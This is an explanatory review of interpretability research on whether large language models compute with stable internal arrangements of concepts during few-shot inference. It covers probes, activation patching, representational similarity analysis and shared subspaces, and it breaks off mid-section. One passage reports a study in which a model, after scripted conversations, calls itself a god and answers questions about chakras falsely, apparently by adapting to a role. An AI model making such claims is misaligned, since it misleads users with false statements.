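# Do Large Language Models Use Structured Concept Representations for In-Context Inference?

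## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, do not change after training. The model can still pick up a new task from a few worked examples at the start of its input, an ability called in-context learning. In-context inference is the process of working out an answer from such examples.

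Researchers who looked inside models during this process found that, in the middle and late stages of processing, the model's internal numbers arrange concepts in a pattern that changes little when the examples change. The open question is whether the model uses this pattern to compute its answer.

### One prompt through a transformer

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts of this kind:

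- a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele
- dried grape ⇒ raisin
- a small very thin pancake ⇒ crepe
- Earth's natural satellite ⇒

The three finished lines are demonstrations, and the unfinished one is the query. The right continuation is "moon", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Llama-3.1 70B, the largest model that Xu and colleagues tested, is a typical one. It first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of 8,192 numbers. Each of the model's 80 layers then updates every token's list, and the updated list is the token's hidden state at that layer.

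The model computes its prediction from the hidden state at the last position, the arrow after "Earth's natural satellite". Before the first layer, this hidden state encodes only the arrow, so it would be the same if the query described something else. By the last layer, it has to favour "moon" over every other token in the vocabulary for the model to predict that word. Any information about satellites it holds by then came from earlier tokens or from the weights.

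Attention heads bring information from other positions into the current one. For each head, the model scores how well the current position matches every position up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of content from those positions to the current hidden state. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, says that attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve stored facts. In the example, a head might bring "satellite" to the arrow, and an MLP might then add the fact that Earth has one natural satellite, along with its name.

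For the hidden state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the update is a plain addition:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_k a_{\ell,k} + m_\ell$$

Here $a_{\ell,k}$ is the output of attention head $k$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP. (The equation omits a rescaling step, which for a given input mostly just reweights the contributions.) Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the final hidden state is the starting one plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. This running sum is called the residual stream. It lets a component in layer 60 use the output of a head in layer 30, and it lets researchers study each term's effect separately.

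After layer 80, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Xu and colleagues took the most probable token at each step until the model ended the line, then checked the result against the target word and its listed synonyms.

### Subspaces, projection and patching

Barez and colleagues explain that a single unit, meaning one of the 8,192 numbers, often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers can't rely on finding one number for "moon" and another for "guitar", so they look for directions that combine many units. A subspace is a set of such directions together with every mixture of them.

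Suppose a hidden state is $h = (2, 1, 5)$ and a direction is $w = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length one. Multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives $1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2$, so $h$ extends 2 units along $w$. Its projection onto $w$ is $2w = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$, and the remainder, $(0.8, -0.6, 5)$, has no component along $w$. The same calculation works with more directions. If the columns of a matrix $W$ are mutually perpendicular directions of length one, the part of $h$ inside their subspace is $WW^\top h$ and the part outside is $h - WW^\top h$. Xu and colleagues split hidden states this way, using what they call a conceptual subspace, which the middle and late layers share.

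Projection shows what a hidden state contains. Researchers test what those contents do with activation patching, in which they copy part of the internal state from one run of the model into another and observe how the output changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives an example. A clean prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then gives "clean" as the query. The corrupted prompt keeps the same query but pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", which removes the pattern of opposites. If copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the probability of "dirty", that output carries something that helps produce opposites. The causal indirect effect of the patch is the change in the probability, or log probability, of the correct answer.

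According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary for it. The two tests can disagree when a model has two routes to the same answer, because restoring either route may be enough to recover the answer, and corrupting only one may have little effect.

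A patch can also be confined to a subspace. Let $(2, 1, 5)$ be the clean hidden state from above and $(4, 2, 1)$ the corrupted one, whose component along $w$ is 4. Patching only along $w$ changes that component to 2, its value in the clean state, and leaves the rest of the corrupted state unchanged, which gives $(2.8, 0.4, 1)$. If the right answer returns, this suggests that the part of the state along $w$ is responsible, since the remainder is still corrupted, but the inference is not conclusive.

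### Two things called a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. That definition covers two quite different things in this literature, and authors seldom say which one they mean.

One meaning of "concept" is the item concept, the thing a query is about. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" share almost no words, but both refer to MOON, so a system that has the concept should treat them alike.

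The other kind of concept is the task concept, the relation that the demonstrations have in common. Opiełka and colleagues study seven concepts of this kind, including antonym, synonym, cause to effect, and singular to plural. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also studies task concepts. It defines a concept as a hidden coordinate of the task that the model has to infer from the demonstrations, and expressly not as a human label.

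Every few-shot prompt involves both an item and a task, and changing the task can change the answer for the same item. When "Germany" follows "Austria ⇒ Vienna" and "China ⇒ Beijing", the answer is "Berlin". When it follows a few English words with their French translations, the answer is "Allemagne".

Evidence about how a model arranges items does not carry over to how it arranges tasks, or vice versa. When Xu and colleagues map a subspace, they hold the relation fixed and vary the item, so they obtain an arrangement of items, such as where MOON lies relative to RAISIN and UKULELE. Opiełka and colleagues compare prompts across relations, which gives an arrangement of tasks. A model could use a compact internal code for "country to capital" and still retrieve each capital as an isolated fact. It could also have a well-ordered map of countries but infer the task from superficial cues such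 as the prompt's format.

### Decodable, effective, used

A researcher who finds an orderly structure of either kind might make three claims about it, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim is that the structure can be decoded. A typical test trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the hidden states, such as the query's category. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that any later layer uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a toy network that adds three numbers and has three internal units. For the input 2, 3, 4, the first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers (5), the second holds the full sum (9) and the third holds the last number (4). The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0, respectively, so the network returns 9. A probe can decode the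 partial sum from the first unit without error, but the network would still return 9 if that unit's value were changed from 5 to 500.

Trained networks show the same gap. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from the internal states of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count from the object tokens, but it no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching those tokens flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. So whether a probe succeeds or fails does not settle whether the information it looks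 for has a causal role.

A stronger claim is that the structure is effective, meaning that changing it changes the answer. Patching and ablation both test this. Ablation removes the structure or replaces it with a neutral value. Barez and colleagues distinguish three measurements. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the structure is removed. Sufficiency is the share that remains when everything else is removed. Specificity is the extent to which the effect is confined to the behaviour in question. They recommend comparing necessity and sufficiency against those of random components of the same size, because enough damage anywhere in a network will change its answers. A changed answer is informative when it fits the content that was put in. For example, replacing MOON with SUN in the hidden state should make the model produce "sun" and not gibberish.

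The strongest claim is that the structure is used, meaning that the model's computation relies on it when nobody intervenes. Effectiveness does not establish this, because an edit can push the hidden state into a configuration that the model never reaches by itself, and later layers may then respond through a pathway that is otherwise inactive. Tang and colleagues, whose evidence comes from patching subspaces, acknowledge that such patches can steer behaviour without identifying the subspace that the original computation relied on.

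Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Only the information about the streets helps explain how the map's owner gets around, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Carrying information corresponds to decodability, and the role in the mechanism corresponds to use. Exploitability is close to effectiveness, but it also requires that the system be able to use the state for its content.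 A map that serves only to soak up spilled milk does not meet this requirement.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for whether a model uses a representation it has formed. A representation is deployable for a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it plays none, even if a probe can easily read it. It is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it.

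A pattern is "deployable" only if it actually plays a causal role, so the term describes use, even though the word suggests a mere capacity. The definitions are also relative to a context, so the same pattern can be deployable for one request and inert for another. A model might use its arrangement of countries to name a capital but ignore it when asked which of two countries lies further north. The accompanying experiments test for failures of this kind on word graphs that a model has to learn from the prompt.

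### Structured inference or surface statistics

The technical question is part of an older argument about what language models do. Sceptics hold that a system trained only to predict text learns statistical associations between strings of words, not concepts. They point to errors that no human would make and to answers that shift with trivial changes of wording. On this view, a model answers "moon" to "Earth's natural satellite" only because the word often occurs near that phrase in the training text. A related view emphasises copying, in which the model finds an earlier stretch of the prompt that resembles the current one and repeats what came next, as induction circuits do. The opposing camp holds that the model abstracts from the wording to a concept, relates it to other concepts and uses those relations to answer. Its supporters can cite performance on unfamiliar tasks that sometimes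 reaches human level.

Literal copying cannot fully explain the answer, since "moon" is not in the prompt. But other in-context abilities might still develop from copying during training. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested that idea with a training method that gives a model no credit for tokens that an induction circuit could predict. The resulting models copied far less and had fewer and weaker induction heads, but they still learned few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. This is decent evidence that other in-context abilities do not develop from copying, but it does not address the explanation based on word associations.

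"Statistics or structure" is a poor way to divide the field, because any structure in a language model came from the statistics of its training text. The two camps disagree over whether a model uses anything more abstract than word associations to get from the prompt to the answer. Yetman contrasts processing by means of representations with memorisation and table look-up, and concludes that representations drive some of the behaviour of language models, though look-up may still drive the rest.

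Harder behavioural tests can help when the rival accounts predict different answers, but they cannot settle the question, because networks with the same behaviour can work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary process with human participants, and the other from conventional training. Each network turns the coordinates of a point into a colour, so the picture shows its behaviour on every possible input. Inside, the evolved network came close to handling each regularity of the image once, in one place, while the conventionally trained one split the same regularities into disconnected and tangled pieces. These are toy networks, and nobody can check a language model on every possible input. But even a complete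 check of the toy networks' behaviour would not reveal this internal difference.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves the point. It describes a network with internal feedback loops and a simple one-way chain whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a given delay after the input, so no number of trials at that delay can distinguish them. More generally, for any network with feedback and any chosen delay, there is a one-way network that behaves the same way at that delay.

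Wrong answers, like correct ones, don't settle whether a language model has the relevant structure. A model that fails a reasoning test may lack that structure, or it may have it and fail to apply it, and its answers alone can't distinguish the two. In Yetman's map example, someone who holds the map upside down will reliably get lost but is still using a map.

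## How models infer a concept from its description, and how stable the result is

In the reverse-dictionary task, a model reads a description, such as "dried grape", and has to produce the word it describes, "raisin". The prompt about Earth's natural satellite is an example. The task is useful for studying a model's internals because researchers know in advance which hidden state to examine, the one at the arrow.

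Most of the test items come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects. Its compilers chose the objects to represent those that American English speakers commonly name, and gave each one a definition, several photographs and, for most purposes, a category such as animal or food.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task as a probe and ran it on 15 open models. Accuracy levelled off at roughly 12 to 24 demonstrations. With no demonstrations and the query phrased as an ordinary sentence, average performance was 25.2% lower than with 24 demonstrations. Scrambling all the words of a description lowered performance by 18%, a smaller loss than we would expect if the models were assembling a definition's meaning from its grammar. Evidently, the models can achieve most of their performance from the words alone, regardless of order.

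### The misleading label

Xu and colleagues' 2025 follow-up study, which focused on LLaMA3-70B, gives the fullest results. They drew demonstrations from a random fifth of the THINGS concepts and used the rest as queries. Over five runs with fresh samples, the model named 79.5% of the objects correctly after one demonstration and 89.5% after 24. Further demonstrations added little. The 23 extra demonstrations therefore account for about ten percentage points, and the model's ability to name most of the objects after one demonstration must come from its weights.

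Xu and colleagues planted a false demonstration to test whether the model was copying answers from the prompt or inferring the concept. Suppose the prompt contains the line "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ K" and the query repeats that description. A model that relies on copying will output "K". LLaMA3-70B copied the false label when it was the only demonstration. As the researchers added correct demonstrations of other objects, the model gradually stopped copying and gave the proper word. The same shift occurred whether the false label was a capital letter, a random string or an unrelated word.

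In a companion condition, the planted line contained the right word, so the model could have scored perfectly by copying it. Instead, its accuracy fell as other demonstrations were added, and ended slightly below its accuracy on queries whose answers were not in the prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to subtle conflicts among the demonstrations, with the other concepts outweighing the identical one. Whatever the cause, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model relies on copying.

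The experiment is weaker evidence against the other kind of look-up, in which the model retrieves an association stored in its weights. A model that has often seen "moon" near "satellite" could also learn from correct demonstrations to ignore the "K". In further tests, the model gave consistent results on three new descriptions of each object, which GPT-3.5 wrote and the researchers checked for variety, so it had not merely memorised particular sentences. It also handled 21,402 concepts from the lexical database WordNet, including verbs, adjectives and adverbs. But a paraphrase of a definition still tends to contain words associated with the answer, and the model kept most of its performance when the descriptions were scrambled, which suggests that such words help a great deal.

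Xu and colleagues tested 66 other models and saw similar trends. Larger models were generally more accurate and better at using the demonstrations.

### How RSA compares two arrangements

The behavioural results don't show what the hidden states at the arrow look like. These states are hard to compare directly across prompts because changing the demonstrations can shift all of them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing only how similar the concepts' hidden states are to one another.

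In a simplified example with three concepts, each hidden state has two numbers instead of 8,192. Under prompt A, RAISIN is $(1, 0)$, CREPE is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and UKULELE is $(0, 1)$. All three states have length one, so multiplying the matching entries of any two and adding the results gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point the same way and 0 for states at right angles. Prompt B rotates all three states by 90 degrees, moving RAISIN to $(0, 1)$, CREPE to $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and UKULELE to $(-1, 0)$. Prompt C keeps RAISIN and UKULELE as they were under A but moves CREPE to $(0.6, 0.8)$.

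| | RAISIN–CREPE | CREPE–UKULELE | RAISIN–UKULELE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Prompt B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Prompt C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last step is to correlate the rows. Spearman's rank correlation, the usual choice, looks only at the order of the entries. If $d$ is the difference between a pair's ranks in two rows and $n$ is the number of pairs, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

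Rows A and B have identical ranks, so their alignment is 1, even though every hidden state moved. Between A and C, two pairs swap ranks, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. A value near 1 therefore means that the pairs of concepts keep their order from most to least similar, even if the concepts themselves have moved.

With three pairs, the measure is crude. The full set of 1,854 concepts has about 1.7 million pairs, so a high value there is unlikely to occur by chance. Xu and colleagues compared hidden states from the second-to-last layer using rank correlation. Cosine similarity and other measures supported the same conclusions.

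### An arrangement that settles as examples accumulate

Xu and colleagues compared the arrangements that LLaMA3-70B formed from fewer demonstrations with the one it formed from 120. Alignment with the 120-demonstration arrangement was already 0.800 after one demonstration. After 24, it was 0.970 and barely varied between runs. Each run used different demonstrations, so the model reached nearly the same arrangement from different examples. Xu and colleagues therefore call the arrangement context-independent.

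Alignment with the reference also had an almost perfect rank correlation with accuracy (0.976). The correlation is based on only a few points, one for each number of demonstrations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.730 to 1.000.

Models that named over 70% of the objects arranged concepts in much the same way, while those that named under 50% differed from these models and from one another. The closer a model's arrangement was to that of LLaMA3-70B, the better it did on the reverse-dictionary task (correlation 0.870) and on other tests of language understanding and reasoning (correlation 0.831).

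### Comparison with people

A stable arrangement can still be an arbitrary product of the training text, so Xu and colleagues compared the arrangement with human judgements, using older word embeddings as baselines. One baseline, FastText, gives each word a single fixed list of numbers learned from the words that occur around it, making it a fair stand-in for the view that there is nothing beyond word associations. Sense vectors refine such embeddings by giving each dictionary sense of a word its own list.

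| Test | LLaMA3-70B | Sense vectors | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity ratings (rank correlation) | 0.776 | 0.513 | 0.464 |
| Human odd-one-out choices (accuracy) | 52.4% | 49.7% | 43.5% |
| Human-assigned categories (accuracy) | 90.6% | 85.1% | 77.9% |

The ratings come from SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people scored for similarity rather than association. "Coffee" and "cup", for instance, are associated but not similar. Word embeddings do worst here, and the gap is large. In the odd-one-out test, people saw pictures of three objects and picked the one that fitted least. Guessing would score 33%, and the best achievable score is 67.7%, given how often people agree with each other. LLaMA3-70B beats the sense vectors on this test by less than three points, and it does worst where people relied on colour or texture.

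The arrangement also captures finer distinctions. When two demonstrations marked the extremes of a scale, such as the smallest and largest animal, the positions of other items between them correlated with human ratings. The median correlation was 0.817, and it exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations of category and feature.

These comparisons give the language model a somewhat unfair advantage, since it receives a full description and a set of examples, while the embeddings are based on a single word. Still, they are evidence that the hidden states do more than reproduce the kind of association that FastText captures.

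The brain data support the same conclusion. Three people viewed pictures of 720 of the objects while in a scanner, and a linear model predicted their brain activity from LLaMA3-70B's hidden states. These states explained considerably more of the activity across the visual system than FastText did. In early visual areas, an embedding fitted to human similarity judgements explained activity that the hidden states did not, which is consistent with the language model's trouble with colour and texture.

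### Why the evidence so far is correlational

In all these analyses, Xu and colleagues read hidden states without changing them. The number of demonstrations drives both quantities behind the 0.976 figure. More demonstrations could raise accuracy by specifying the task more clearly, and separately make the hidden states more orderly, without that order contributing to the accuracy. The correlation across models has a similar weakness, because larger models with more training data tend to have both better scores and more similar arrangements.

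A second difficulty is that the hidden states come from one layer before the output, where the state at the arrow nearly determines which word the model will produce. If the model is about to call a crepe a "waffle", its state for CREPE will probably be close to its state for WAFFLE, which will distort every similarity involving CREPE. Mistakes would then disturb the arrangement, and fewer mistakes would restore it, whichever process produced the words.

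A control from the 2024 study partly addresses this second worry. Xu and colleagues also gave models prompts of the form "raisin ⇒ raisin", which call for the same output word as the descriptions but require only repetition. A classifier that assigned each internal state to the category with the nearest average was right about 60% to 85% of the time on states from these prompts, compared with about 90% on states from descriptions. The output word alone therefore does not determine how the states are grouped, but this result does not show that the model needs the better grouping to find the word.

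Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion that models work token by token and do not necessarily use these representations during ordinary text generation. In their 2026 study, they attempt a causal test using a subspace found through the same task.

### Geometry that accompanies successful inference

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) compares a model's hidden states when it makes an inference with its hidden states when it fails to. The task is borrowed from neuroscience. On each trial, the model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers for all four words swap without notice.

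The trials just after a swap help show whether a model has learned each word separately or picked up the hidden rule. In the first case, it must get each word wrong before correcting its answer. In the second, it can get one word wrong, reverse all four answers, and be right on the other three words before seeing any evidence on them. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first such trial was significantly above chance. This happened in 16.2% of sessions with the base models they studied, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models showed inference more often, and people far more often still.

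The model's hidden states encoded the rule in a more general way in sessions with inference than in those without. Zeng and Wang trained a classifier to identify the current rule from the hidden states for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85.0% of the time in sessions with inference and 75.4% in those without. For each word, they also computed the difference between its average state under one rule and its average state under the other. These difference vectors were more nearly parallel in sessions with inference, scoring 0.495 against 0.407, where 1 means exactly parallel. The states did not encode everything more clearly in sessions with inference, since the word's identity could be read from them almost perfectly in both kinds of session.

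But that code was also present in the sessions without inference, where a classifier could read the rule with about 90% accuracy just before a new word appeared. The model seems to have held this information and failed to apply it, but the measurement is too coarse to be sure. Zeng and Wang kept only correct trials, and at most three trials between swaps test inference, so the figures mostly reflect trials after the model had relearned its answers.

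Unlike Xu and colleagues in their 2024 and 2025 studies, they also intervened on the models. Fine-tuning the models on sequences from the task, with new made-up words, raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 76.1% and made the difference vectors more parallel. In a second experiment, they trained the models only to make such vectors parallel, with no text prediction. The share rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Training the higher layers this way gave a gain of 0.206, while training only the lower layers gave a gain of 0.048, which was not statistically significant.

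The second result is more impressive because nothing in the training directly rewarded right answers. But to compute the loss, Zeng and Wang had to sort the hidden states by the true rule, the correct response and the outcome. The models may have improved because they were trained on that information, regardless of the geometry the loss imposed. A control that used the same labels without rewarding parallel vectors would distinguish between the two explanations. Because both experiments changed the weights, they show that training can give a model a geometry that accompanies better inference, but not whether the original models used their own geometry for inference.

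Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, took the labels for their task from the models' own hidden states. They ran a set of sentences through a model, chose a direction $w$ at some layer, and labelled each sentence by the side on which its state $h$ fell:

$$y = 1 \text{ if } w \cdot h > 0, \text{ otherwise } y = 0$$

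The model then saw labelled sentences in a prompt and had to label a new one. The researchers picked some directions along which the states varied a lot and others along which they varied little. Models quickly learned the labels from high-variance directions but did poorly on low-variance ones, even after hundreds of examples.

Changing the direction changed how well the models learned, so the result is more than a correlation. Variance need not be the cause, though, because high-variance directions may also follow distinctions that are easy to put into words. By design, a linear classifier could read every label from the model's states, yet the model often could not learn the labels from examples. Elazar and colleagues had found the same difference between what a probe can read and what a model depends on.

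As learning succeeded, the final-layer states of the two classes moved further apart and each class became more compact. Accuracy rose with a measure of how easily a flat boundary could separate the classes ($r = 0.83$) and fell with the number of dimensions over which each class spread ($r = -0.87$). The earlier concern about reading states near the output applies more strongly here, because a model that gives two classes different labels has to separate them by the last layer. The models' answers most resembled those of a simple procedure that averages the examples of each class and picks the class whose average is nearer. More flexible procedures, run on the same hidden states, labelled the sentences more accurately than the models did.

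In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. In separate runs without the questions, they recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence. Linear probes on these states predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then made two low-dimensional maps of the emotions, one from the ratings and one from the hidden states. Distances between emotions on the two maps correlated at 0.92. The correlation was 0.89 for story genres and 0.71 for a set of arbitrary, unrelated concepts, so much of the match does not depend on the concepts being related.

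Bigelow and colleagues steered the model by adding a vector to its hidden states to push them towards one concept. Pushing towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering tended to spill over more between emotions that were closer on the map ($r = 0.65$; for genres, 0.42). We would expect this if the model based its ratings on a shared space of emotions, but also if sad passages in the training stories were often angry, since a vector built from those passages would contain some of both. The interventions change the ratings, but do not show which explanation is correct.

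Successful inference may not have the same geometric signature in every task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2 models, the path that hidden states trace through a text became straighter as context accumulated in natural language and in structured grid tasks, but few-shot tasks showed no such consistent link.

### Contexts that rearrange the concepts

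Xu and colleagues report stability under only a mild change in the prompt. They vary which objects serve as demonstrations, but every prompt pairs true descriptions with words and asks for the same thing. Their result leaves open what happens when more of the context changes than the examples.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and then in sentences that directed attention to a category, sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge. They measured each word's displacement by subtracting its hidden state in the neutral sentence from its hidden state in the new one. In the 23 models they tested, the best single direction explained between 7% and 15% of the variance in these displacements, so context did not simply push all concepts in a common direction.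 Concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

The pattern of these movements was similar enough across models that Hu and colleagues could predict displacements in one model from relations among displacements in another. They conclude that concepts have stable relations to one another but flexible positions. RSA is designed to detect these relations and ignore positions, so their results fit those of Xu and colleagues well.

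Relations between concepts can also change if the prompt contradicts them. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the days of the week now came in a scrambled order. They averaged the hidden states for each day over several prompts and used RSA to compare their arrangement with two ideal circles, one in the natural order and one in the imposed order. Without the new rule, the arrangements of days, months and clock hours scored about 0.6 to 0.8 for the natural order. With the rule, Gemma-31B's arrangement of the days scored 0.87 for the imposed order and $-0.03$ for the natural one.

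At the token for the day itself, the model's hidden states still followed the natural week, and they shifted to the imposed order only towards the end of the sentence. The same arrangement can therefore look fixed or flexible, depending on which token a researcher examines. The result also depends on model size. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the natural circle despite the rule, and Llama-3.1-8B did not form the new circle at all.

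David and Fomin also ran a causal test in which they replaced the activation for one day with that for another. The large models then answered with the day that followed the substitute in the scrambled order. This shows that the models act on the day's identity in the patched activation and apply the new rule to it. David and Fomin take it as proof that the models use the new map, but a model could give the same answer without a circular representation by finding the substitute in the stated list and reading off the next entry.

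*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast with a context-independent structure. The researchers fitted a "factuality" direction in the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. Such a direction might track what the model is supposed to say instead of what is true, so they included, in the data used to fit it, prompts that told the model it was "opposite day" and should answer everything wrongly.

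They then replayed scripted conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and another in which it describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. True and false answers to questions on the conversation's topic switched sides, while those to general science questions stayed where they were. The model's own answers also changed, with accuracy on the questions about chakras falling from 77.8% before the conversation to zero after it, while accuracy on general factual questions was still 95%. When the script had two sides argue over whether they were conscious, the states switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, and a 4-billion-parameter model showed little change in either conversation.

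Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is adapting to a role rather than revising a belief. They caution that they could not check whether these states shaped the answer, because they read the states after the answer token was in place. In a separate experiment, they steered the model before it answered, along a direction that normally biases it towards "yes". This steering biased it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, but still towards "yes" after the one about consciousness.

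These findings need not contradict an alignment of 0.970. RSA summarises all the directions in the hidden states at once, so a direction that contributes little to the total can reverse with little effect on the result. For example, the states $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Changing the sign of the second number in $(10, -1)$ raises the similarity only to 1, although it completely reverses that number for anyone relying on it. The arrangement of objects can therefore be stable while a particular direction is not, and a researcher who plans to edit a direction or a subspace has to check that it still means the same thing in the prompt at hand.

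## How the shared subspace is found

The arrangement of concepts that RSA revealed in LLaMA3-70B belonged to whole hidden states at one layer. To test whether a model computes with such an arrangement, researchers need a set of directions that carries it, which they can edit while leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Xu and colleagues' 2026 study looks for these directions in Llama-3.1 70B and five smaller models. It compares many layers because a structure has to persist across layers for later ones to use it.

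### The directions along which concepts differ

Each run uses one set of demonstrations, usually 24, and each prompt adds a single query to that set. At every layer, Xu and colleagues record the hidden state at the last token, which is the arrow after the query. Stacking the states from layer $\ell$ gives a matrix $X_\ell$ with $n$ rows, one for each query concept, and $d$ columns, one for each number in the hidden state. The concepts are in the same row order at every layer. Because the prompts in a run share their demonstrations, any difference between two rows comes from the queries.

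Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the matrix as $X_\ell = U\Sigma V^\top$ to find the directions along which the rows differ most. If we first subtract the average state, the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the concepts vary along them, and the squares of the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ measure that variation. For each layer, Xu and colleagues keep the fewest leading directions that cover 95% of the variance. If the squared singular values were 60, 25, 11 and 4, the first three directions would cover 96%, so the layer's subspace would have three dimensions.

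### Overlap between layers

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces coincide. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle that remains when we consider only directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until the directions run out. For two subspaces of $r$ dimensions, Xu and colleagues take the mean squared cosine of these angles as the overlap:

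$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

For example, suppose one plane in three-dimensional space contains the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and another contains $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0.6,0.8)$. They share the direction $(1,0,0)$, so the first angle is zero and its cosine is 1. The angle between the remaining directions, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0.6,0.8)$, has a cosine of 0.6. The overlap is therefore $(1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68$.

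That sounds substantial, but two planes with random orientations would do about as well. To see why, let the columns of $A$ and $B$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the two subspaces. The overlap then equals $\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top BB^\top)/r$, where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $B$ is random, no direction in the $d$-dimensional space is special, so $BB^\top$ averages to a multiple of the identity matrix. Its trace is always $r$, so the multiple must be $r/d$, and

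$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{r}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(AA^\top) = \frac{r}{d}$$

Two random planes in three dimensions have an expected overlap of 0.667, so an overlap of 0.68 is no evidence that the planes are related.

In Llama-3.1 70B, the subspaces of the early layers overlap little. The overlap rises at around layers 36 to 40 and stays high through most of the remaining layers. The number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance jumps at about the same depth. Xu and colleagues interpret this jump as the model integrating information from the prompt into a higher-dimensional space.

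Larger subspaces also overlap more by chance, but this explains only a small part of the rise. A layer needs no more directions than there are concepts (1,854 in THINGS), so the chance overlap in this model is at most $1854/8192$, or 23%. The residual stream is a more serious alternative explanation. If later layers add little to what has already built up there, they will overlap because the representation changes little between them. High overlap would then show that information written by earlier layers persists, but not whether later layers use it.

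### A shared description of the concepts

Two layers can hold the same distinctions along different directions. Generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) allows for this by giving each layer its own linear map into a common description. In its standard form, with a small penalty on large weights, it solves

$$\min_{G,\,W_\ell}\ \sum_\ell\left(\|G - X_\ell W_\ell\|_F^2 + \lambda\|W_\ell\|_F^2\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G^\top G = I$$

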